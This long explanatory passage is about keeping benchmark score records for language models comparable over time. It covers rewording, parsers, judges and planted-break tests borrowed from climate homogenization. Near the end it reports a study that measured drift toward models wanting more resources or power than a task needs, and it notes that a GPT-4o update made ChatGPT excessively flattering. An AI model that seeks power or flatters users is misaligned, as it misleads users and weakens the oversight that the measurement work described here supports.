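Melanie Sclar and co-authors found in 2023 that formatting alone could move a model's accuracy by tens of points. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, went further and reworded the questions themselves:

1. Software detects what a problem contains, such as numbers or names, and picks suitable kinds of rewording. The study used 32 kinds, from extra whitespace to retelling the problem as a chef or a detective might.
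2. One language model writes the rewordings, and another discards any that would change the right answer. "30 minutes" may become "half an hour", but "8 days" may not become "72 hours". About 20 rewordings per problem passed this check.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewording once, at temperature 0. A third language model marks the answers.
4. A problem counts as negative drift if the model got the original right and at least one rewording wrong. It counts as positive drift if the model got the original wrong and at least one rewording right.

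The team tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. On average, the models solved 59.4% of the problems as originally worded. They solved the original but failed at least one rewording on 45.9% of problems (negative drift), and failed the original but solved at least one rewording on 28.8% (positive drift). On average, they therefore solved 13.5% of problems under every wording and 88.2% under at least one, a gap of 74.7 points.

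No single format change would move a record that far. The gap is between the share of problems a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one, so adding rewordings can only widen it. One rewording chosen at random revealed just 30% of the problems that flipped under the full set. Flips in opposite directions also partly cancel out in an average. For example, rewriting problems with symbols made 25.3% of right answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right. At those rates, a model that starts at 59.4% would lose 15 points and gain 8, a net fall of about 7.

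Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the strongest models' scores depend most on wording, but much of this effect comes from those models' high starting scores. GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, so rewording could raise its score by at most 5.2 points. Of the problems each model originally solved, GPT-OSS-20B failed at least one rewording of 60%, compared with 94% for the much weaker Mistral-7B.

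To test its measurement method, the team repeated the study with different models as the writer of the rewordings, the validator and the judge. Average negative drift fell by up to 11.9 points, to 34.0%, while positive drift moved by at most 2.9 points. The paper describes both shifts as within its confidence intervals, but the widest interval is ±4.4 points. Changing only the writer made a difference of 1.7 points, so most of the fall must come from the validator and the judge, which the team replaced together. No people checked either of them. The ranking of models by how easily rewording broke their answers hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.98), so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the effect.

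### Stronger models and better scoring

The eight models have between 7 and 34 billion parameters, and larger ones seem steadier. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) used four equivalent wordings in a medical imaging test. Agreement across the wordings, where 1 means identical decisions, was 0.964 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.947 for GPT-5, while weaker open models often changed their decisions. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with several prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than chance would explain with so few questions.

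Some of the sensitivity to prompt format in earlier studies also came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the software compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When the model wrote out its answers and a judge marked them, the standard deviation was half a point.

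People also marked a sample of the answers, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and layout but kept the questions. Their changes are more like a tester's edits to a template than the rewordings in the Wording Effect study are.

### A panel of prompt formats

A fixed format may not suit every version of the model equally well. An update might make a model take "Answer with one letter" more literally and skip the reasoning it used to write first. Its score would then fall because its behaviour had changed, but not necessarily because it had lost ability, as with GPT-4 and the happy numbers. Researchers can't tell such a shift from a loss of ability if the record uses only one format.

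A small panel of formats can, if the tester runs all of them on every date. Suppose four formats use the same 1,000 questions, and the main one falls from 72 to 60 after an update:

| Prompt format | Before | After, if the break is mostly format-specific | After, if the break is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main format: one letter only | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| Reasoning, then a letter | 75 | 73 | 64 |
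| Answer as structured data | 70 | 66 | 57 |
| Instructions after the question | 71 | 68 | 59 |

The average change in the other three formats estimates the general part of the break:

**format-specific change = change in the main format − average change in the other formats**

In the middle column of results, the main format falls by 12 points, while the other formats fall by 2, 4 and 3, an average of 3. The change specific to the main format is therefore −12 − (−3), or −9 points. In the last column, the other formats fall by 12 points on average, so none of the main format's change is specific to it. If about 20% of results change in each format, independently of the others, the standard error is 0.8 points for the general change (the average across the other formats) and 1.6 points for the format-specific change.

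The panel requires 4,000 answers per date. Giving each of the three extra formats its own 250 questions reduces this to 1,750 and raises the standard error of the format-specific part to only 2.2 points. The formats should differ in ways that an update might affect, such as whether the model may reason before answering and how it must present the answer. Each format should also have its own line on the chart, because a 12-point fall in one format lowers the average of all four by only 3 points.

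A change of judge would lower all four formats as well, so the frozen model should also answer the panel:

| | Frozen model steady | Frozen model falls in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Only the main format falls | The service responds differently to that format | The main template or its parser changed |
| All formats fall | The service got worse more generally | The judge or a shared part of the harness changed |

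Analysts still need to check the raw replies for the top left cell, because the service may have started writing correct answers in a format that the parser can't read, as happened with the code in the ChatGPT study.

A panel also makes it easier to change the main format later, because the tester can switch to another format in the panel that already has results from the same model versions.

### Sampling settings and token limits

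GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test, has no standard settings. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run it and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, along with different prompts. A tester who switches libraries may therefore change both the temperature and the prompt. When a model works as an agent, the scaffold (the software that gives it tools and runs its actions) matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

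Token limits affect some tests far more than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much more room than usual and let them submit several answers:

| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
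| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the models received feedback from the software on whether each answer was correct, which few real users could provide. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at lower limits than most of the newer ones. A fixed limit can therefore hide progress when an update lets a model solve harder problems by thinking for longer, because the harness may cut it off before it finishes. The share of replies that end at the limit is worth plotting next to the score. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath limit tenfold because models were reaching it increasingly often. It reran only some recent, strong models, so comparisons with the others mix scores from two limits.

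If the harness records how many tokens a model had used when it reached each answer, the tester can use stored runs to work out the score under a lower token limit, but not under a higher one. This works only if the model isn't given the limit. Epoch's FrontierMath prompt states the limit, so a model might plan its work differently if the limit changed.

The company hosting a model can also affect test results. Epoch found that some hosts cut off open models' answers before the limit the tester had set, which makes the models look weaker unless the harness records why each reply ended.

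### One set of answers, three parsers

The parser, which finds the final answer in a reply and compares it with the right one, can matter more than any of these settings. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three parsers to the same 4,000 replies from Qwen3-8B. The first looked for a line starting with "Answer:", the second also accepted an answer in a box, and the third used algebra software to recognize that 0.5 equals 1/2. The post then repeated this after extra training had made the model's answers shorter:

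| Parser | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only | 18.6% | 85.0% | +66.4 |
| Also accepts a box | 78.2% | 85.7% | +7.6 |
| Algebra software | 96.4% | 93.0% | −3.4 |

The trained model more often put its answer on the line the prompt had asked for, without a box. The first parser scored this change as a very large gain and the third as a small loss. A fourth version, which accepted both styles and used the algebra software, raised the trained model's score by 3.2 points and the original's by at most 0.7. By that measure, training had barely changed the model's accuracy. Using one parser throughout would not have prevented the error.

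The same problem affected a public leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the old parser expected every answer to end with a fixed sentence. After replacing the parser, the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models on 1,324 mathematics problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points, but scores for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. Adding 4.66 points to every old score would have left the scores for those families far too low. Comparing the old scores with those of a reference model wouldn't have fixed this unless the reference model wrote its answers in the same style.

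### METR's new tasks and new software

METR, a group that tests what AI agents can do, changed its tasks and its test software together in January 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

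| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon dropped from 165 to 131 days, though no model had changed.

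METR ran some models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, which allows the same two-by-two comparison as for judges. For o3, the horizons in minutes were:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. These estimates are very uncertain (the interval for the 119-minute estimate is 73 to 201 minutes), so the difference between the two software effects could be noise. A task-by-task comparison on the old tasks found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while three other models showed no clear difference. METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and random variation between runs.

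METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It had run two models on the new tasks with the old software before the provider withdrew those models, so their new estimates reflect the change in tasks but not the change in software.

Even a correction to the final calculation can change some models' estimates more than others'. METR (2026) later fixed a mistake in the statistical model used to estimate time horizons, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less.

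Epoch AI handles large revisions by starting a new record. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and Epoch lists the two versions as separate benchmarks. A tester who has saved the result for each question can also continue a smaller record on the unchanged questions. METR kept 102 of its original 170 tasks unrevised, so the change in tasks would not affect scores on those 102 alone.

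## Adjusting the record and testing the whole procedure

Once a tester knows what caused a break, they have to decide what to do with the earlier scores. They can close the old record and begin a new one, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. They can also leave the record as it is, have the current judge rescore the old answers, or adjust the old scores by a fixed number of points.

### Leave, rescore, adjust or split

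| Treatment | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Leave the record alone | The model's behaviour changed, nobody knows the cause, or the artifact is smaller than the error in its correction |
| Rescore the old answers | The judge, rubric or parser changed, and the harness saved the answers |
| Adjust the old scores | Rescoring is impossible or too expensive, and an overlap or anchor set shows nearly the same offset for all kinds of answers |
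| Split the record | There was no overlap, most of the questions changed, or the new judge ranks answers differently and the old answers are gone |

Rescoring is the first choice when the original answers have been saved, but it can't correct for a change of prompt format. In that case the tester has to either measure the offset by running both formats on the same model version or split the record at the change.

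A small artifact may not be worth adjusting. Applying an estimated offset with a standard error of 1 point improves the record if the true offset is larger than 1 point, and tends to make it worse if the true offset is smaller. If a new judge seems half a point stricter, with a standard error of 1 point, it is simpler to log the change and leave the scores alone. The scores should also stay as they are when nobody can find the cause of a break, with the date marked on the chart. The tester should always keep the raw scores, since later evidence may overturn an adjustment.

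### Moving old scores to the present scale

Climatologists usually leave the latest part of a temperature series alone and move the earlier parts to match it. The same convention suits model records, because new scores then need no correction when they arrive. If the offset of a judge change is the new judge's average minus the old judge's average on the same answers, then

**adjusted score = recorded score + the offsets of all later changes**

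Suppose a record stood at 72 in January. A stricter judge with an offset of −6 replaced the original in April, and a more lenient one with an offset of +2 replaced that judge in September. On the present scale, the January score becomes 72 − 6 + 2 = 68. For scores between April and September, only +2 is added.

The tester should calculate the offset from answers similar to those whose scores need adjusting. In the earlier example with two judges, the new judge scored the old answers 6 points lower than the old judge did, and the new answers 9 points lower. Subtracting 6 from the old score of 72 gives 66, which is the score the new judge gave those answers. A tester who had run both judges only on new answers would subtract 9 and get 63. Since the latest score is 60, behaviour would then appear to have declined by 3 points instead of 6.

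Errors build up along a chain of offsets. Suppose a record has five judge changes, and a separate overlap for each one gives its offset with a standard error of 1 point. The adjustment between the first and last segments then has a standard error of

**√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.2 points**

Neighbouring segments are comparable to within about 2 points, but the first and last only to within about 4.4, so a decline of 4 points over the whole record could come entirely from the adjustments. The 4.4 figure assumes that the errors in the five adjustments are independent. If every overlap is off by half a point in the same direction, perhaps because the tester always used easy answers, the errors add up to 2.5 points, and larger samples don't reduce them.

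An anchor set avoids much of the build-up if every judge scores the same anchors. The five offsets then add up to the last judge's average minus the first judge's. If those two judges disagree on 20% of 1,000 anchors, the standard error of this sum is 1.4 points, however many judges came between them.

A tester can also estimate all the offsets together. In the example with changes of −6 and +2, the first and third judges could both score another batch of stored answers. Suppose that comparison gives an offset of −1 between them, while the chain gives −4. The three measurements disagree by 3 points in total. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the best fit spreads the disagreement equally and changes each of them by 1 point:

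| Offset | Measured | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First to second judge | −6 | −5 |
| Second to third judge | +2 | +3 |
| First to third judge | −1 | −2 |

The joint estimates are consistent, since −5 + 3 = −2. The January score becomes 70 instead of 68, and the standard error of its adjustment falls from 1.4 points to 0.8. With more judges and batches, software computes the joint estimates by least squares. It treats each average as a level for the batch plus an offset for the judge, sets the current judge's offset to zero, and finds the values that best fit all the averages.

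The three-point disagreement is 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. A much larger disagreement would suggest that the offsets depend on which answers the judges score, in which case the tester should rescore or split the record.

### What calibration repaired in the essay scores

Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders tested how well a mean offset works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, on a scale of 1,000. In a simulation, Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays, shifting its scores by the average gap. Over many random draws of the 100 essays, the false decline shrank from 133 points to 0.1. With a single calibration, the error would be within about 13 points in 95% of cases.

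Scores for single essays improved much less. Averaged over all the judges, the typical distance from the human score fell from 191 points to 160. Ten calibration essays brought it down to 167, so collecting more would have gained little. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which a single offset can't remove. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so some of the error is probably in those scores. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the distance to 154. Matching the whole distribution of scores gave 178, because this method also fitted chance features of the calibration essays.

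An offset that corrects the average can still leave a pass rate wrong. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were ones that people had passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed, and 1% were the reverse. After calibration the figures were 10% and 16%, so the pass rate went from 55 percentage points too low to 6 points too high. If a record consists of pass rates, the tester should therefore measure the offset in pass rates.

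The offset also varied with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Some of this is a statistical illusion, because many essays with very high human scores were lucky with their grader. Sunkavalli checked for this with four sets of English essays that two people had scored independently, using one person's scores to sort the essays and the other's for comparison. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in one. Where the pattern holds, an offset measured while a service was mediocre will be wrong after the service improves.

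### Blind tests with planted breaks

Nobody knows the true record behind a real series, so testers can't check an adjusted record against it. Climatologists instead build artificial temperature records, insert breaks of known size and ask other people to find and remove the breaks. *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) reports on a large exercise of this kind, run by the European project HOME.

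Venema generated networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations that imitated real ones, each with a century of monthly temperatures. Each station received about five breaks at random dates, with a typical size of 0.8 °C. In 30% of the networks, almost a third of the stations also had a break on the same date, usually in the same direction. Some stations had a slow false trend, like one caused by a tree growing nearby. Every network also had its own random climate trend, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about global warming. Participants returned 25 sets of homogenized data before Venema revealed where the breaks were.

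The table gives results for 111 stations. The trend error is the typical difference between the true trend and the trend after homogenization.

| Method | Planted breaks found | Break-free years wrongly flagged | Trend error (°C per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No homogenization | – | – | 1.19 |
| PRODIGE | 35% | 2% | 0.33 |
| MASH | 63% | 9% | 0.35 |
| ACMANT | 50% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Pairwise algorithm | 34% | under 0.5% | 0.69 |
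| Single-series method | 21% | 1% | 2.52 |

(MASH reports breaks for each calendar month separately, which inflates both of its detection figures.)

PRODIGE and Menne and Williams's pairwise algorithm found almost the same share of breaks, but PRODIGE left only half as much trend error. One likely reason is that PRODIGE estimates all its adjustments jointly, although its users also picked the breaks by hand. ACMANT's trend error later fell from 0.63 to 0.23 after its developer adopted joint estimation and made other changes. By then the answers were public, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

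The single-series method, which tested each station without comparing it with its neighbours, more than doubled the trend error. It flagged few break-free years, but it couldn't separate the random climate trend from a change at the station. Adjusting a model record wherever software finds a break, with no other records for comparison, carries the same risk.

The user's experience also mattered. PRODIGE halved the trend error in the regional averages when its developers used it. First-time users didn't reduce the error at all, though they worked on only six of the 15 networks.

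MULTITEST, a later Spanish project, tested only programs that run without human help, so it could repeat each experiment 100 times. In *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation*, Guijarro, López and colleagues inserted random breaks whose size changed with the season. ACMANT reduced the typical error in the monthly temperatures from 0.82 °C to 0.34 °C, and the pairwise algorithm reduced it to 0.48 °C. Single-series methods increased it to about 1.07 °C.

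Guijarro and colleagues also planted shifts in the same direction at many stations within a few years. When 70% of a network shifted, methods that compare stations in pairs did better than those that use an averaged reference. But in a test where 36 of 40 stations shifted upwards around 1975, every method left a false trend because it treated the shared shift as a change in climate. In a record of model behaviour, a frozen model would reveal such a shared shift.

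### Breaks that come and go

Artificial records may be easier to repair than real ones, and most tests on them run each program only once on each record. The US weather agency NOAA reruns the pairwise algorithm almost every day, as new readings arrive for its worldwide temperature dataset. In *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records*, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) compared 3,689 versions of this dataset that O'Neill had downloaded over ten years. They also collected the histories of more than 800 European stations.

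The reported breaks changed from one version to the next. In the current edition of the dataset, 64% of all reported break dates appeared in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Only 19% lay within a year of a documented event at the station, and 67% had none within three years. At Valentia Observatory in Ireland, the algorithm missed a station move in 2001, although parallel measurements had shown that the move lowered readings by 0.3 °C. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that many of the adjustments may be spurious.

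The 64% understates the daily dataset's stability, because it gives a date found in 2% of runs as much weight as a date found in all of them. If each group of dates appeared at about the middle of its frequency range, the rare dates would make up only about a fifth of the adjustments in any one day's version. Small differences in dating also inflate the count. At Cheb in the Czech Republic, 77% of runs placed a break in November 2012, June 2013 or August 2013. This is probably one break, but the study counts it as three. The adjustment to the station's overall trend still varied, falling between −0.8 and −0.5 °C per century in only 59% of runs.

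Station histories are incomplete, and NOAA runs the algorithm on European stations without using them. A break with no matching document could be false, or it could come from a change that nobody wrote down.

Defenders of NOAA's adjustments mostly answer a different charge, that the agency alters data to exaggerate warming. The fact-checking site Science Feedback points out that the algorithm produced very few false breaks in blind tests and tended to adjust too little. The HOME results support both points. The algorithm flagged almost no break-free years, and it removed 42% of the trend error at single stations but only 8% in the regional averages. The website Skeptical Science adds that neighbouring stations support the adjustments, as do reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a weather model. These arguments concern the dataset as a whole and don't show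 that a particular adjustment at one station is right, or explain why it should vanish the next day.

Climatologists are still revising the algorithm. Between 1880 and 1940, NOAA's land temperatures average 0.14 °C cooler than those of Britain's Climatic Research Unit, and differences in how the two groups handle poorly documented changes could explain such a gap. Two revisions proposed in 2024 account for autocorrelation. One changes the threshold for a break, and the other replaces repeated splitting with penalized fitting.

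If a tester reruns break detection every week, last year's scores could also change from week to week. To prevent this, the tester should record each adjustment as a fixed entry in the change log, with its size, its evidence and a version number, and revise old entries only on announced dates. Before accepting a break, the tester can rerun the detection a hundred times, leaving out a random tenth of the questions each time, and count how often the break reappears. Another easy check is to try two or three detection methods on the same record, as researchers now do with early temperature series.

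But even a break that returns every time may be a real behavioural shift, and adjusting it away would hide the decline the tester wanted to find. An algorithm's detection of a break therefore never justifies adjusting a model record without direct evidence of an artifact from rescored answers, an overlap or a frozen model.

### A planted-break test for model records

A similar blind test for model records would cover the whole procedure, from detection to correction. TinyChange did this only for detecting changes to a model's weights, without any scores to correct. A fuller test could work like this:

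1. Two frozen models run on the tester's own hardware. One plays the hosted service and the other is the reference. Each answers 1,000 questions ten times in the usual prompt format and ten times in a second format.
2. An altered version of the first model does the same. It could have a new system prompt, a lower limit on reasoning or weights rounded to a lower precision.
3. Two judges score all 60,000 answers.
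4. To create one week of a record, software picks one of the ten stored answers to each question at random. Fifty-two such weeks make a year in which nothing changes.
5. To plant a behavioural shift, the software starts to draw the service's answers from the altered version on a chosen date. For a judge change, it switches both models to the second judge's scores, and for a format change it switches both to answers in the second format.
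6. Someone else analyses the records without knowing what changed. They get a change log that omits some real changes and lists a few that had no effect.

The stored answers show how large each planted change is. If about 20% of results differ between two runs of the same model, averaging ten answers per question gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for each model's score on these questions and about 0.45 points for the difference between two versions. Mixing the versions produces smaller changes. If the altered model scores 8 points lower, drawing half of the answers from it lowers the recorded score by 4 points, and drawing 16% of them from it imitates a fault that affects only some requests. Reusing the stored answers makes the variance of the weekly noise a tenth too small.

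A real change of judge affects some answers more than others, so simply subtracting 5 points from one set of scores after a certain date would make the test too easy. HOME included a simplified version of its data with plain random noise, and in a follow-up comparison, trend errors were about 15% smaller on the simplified data.

The planted changes should include hard cases, such as a judge and a model that change on the same day, a bug that the provider fixes six weeks later, and a slow decline. Some records should contain no change. A hundred such records would be enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

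| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Hits | Planted changes with a reported break within two weeks |
| False alarms | Reported breaks with no planted change within two weeks |
| Wrong attributions | Hits for which the analyst named the wrong component |
| Trend error | Trend of the corrected record minus the true trend in the model's behaviour |

Wrong attributions should be counted separately, because finding a break in the right week but blaming the wrong cause can do as much damage as missing it. Suppose a stricter judge lowers the scores by 5 points halfway through the year while the model stays the same. A straight line through the uncorrected scores falls by 7.5 points a year, although the true trend is zero. An analyst who finds the break but blames the model leaves the whole error in place. Now suppose the model got worse by 5 points and the analyst blames the judge. The true trend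 is −7.5 points a year, but the corrected record shows no trend.

The comparison should also include the uncorrected record, as it did in HOME. If a procedure produces a larger trend error than the raw scores have, the tester should leave the scores unadjusted.

### A study that planted changes in the model

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026, runs part of such a test. The study fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. It then asked the models unrelated questions, including 180 about whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. Another language model labelled the replies.

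To measure how much results vary when nothing changes, the study first asked each of 40 model setups all the questions about self-interest twice. The two rounds differed significantly for only two setups, as expected by chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest change that the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, so the smallest detectable change was at least 6.5 points.

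The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers changed for Qwen, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test found no change until 90% of the training answers were harmful, although the same model with reasoning off had already shifted by 30 points at 75%. Reporting no break at 75% would be correct for a record of the service with reasoning on, because users would have seen almost no difference. But if the provider later switched reasoning off to save money, a large shift would appear that day, and the tester would probably blame the new setting alone. Running a small part of the test with reasoning off would have given an earlier warning.

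An overall average can also hide a planted change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score for the fully harmful version fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

The study found one artifact by accident. Readings of the unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers, roughly as much as the smallest change the test could detect.

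The study didn't plant any changes of judge or prompt format, so it shows how sensitive the test is but not whether anyone could have identified what caused a change. It also didn't test provider updates. In its main experiments one judge scored everything, and rescoring 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The problem would have been much harder if the judge had changed halfway through.

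### Changes that providers have confirmed

Real updates can supplement planted ones when the provider has confirmed what happened and when. A tester whose record covers one of these dates can check whether the procedure finds the right answer:

| Date | Confirmed change | What a correct analysis should report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update three days later | Two model breaks in ChatGPT, none in a dated API snapshot |
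| 25 August 2025 | Serving faults at Anthropic began to corrupt some outputs | A model break that affects only some requests |
| 29 January 2026 | Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another | A model break at that host only |
| March and April 2026 | Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code | Model breaks in Claude Code, none in the direct API |

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A weekly test would more likely than not have missed those three days. It would also have needed questions that reveal flattery, which arithmetic and coding tests don't include. OpenAI's own checks before the release didn't specifically test for flattery.

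Anthropic's September 2025 account of its faults includes a figure that can be used for a rough check of sensitivity. In the worst hour, 16% of requests were misrouted. If those requests produced passing answers half as often as usual, a pass rate of 70% would have fallen by 5.6 points. That is about the smallest drop that two runs of 1,000 new questions can reliably show, and the drop would have been smaller in most other hours.

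Analysts who know these dates may find breaks there because they expect to. A colleague should therefore replace the dates with week numbers, remove the model's name and mix the record with others from quiet periods. Confirmed changes tend to be the ones that users noticed, so a procedure that finds all of them may still miss smaller updates. These cases can test whether the procedure dates and attributes a break correctly. Only planted changes can test the size of a correction, because providers rarely publish how far scores moved.
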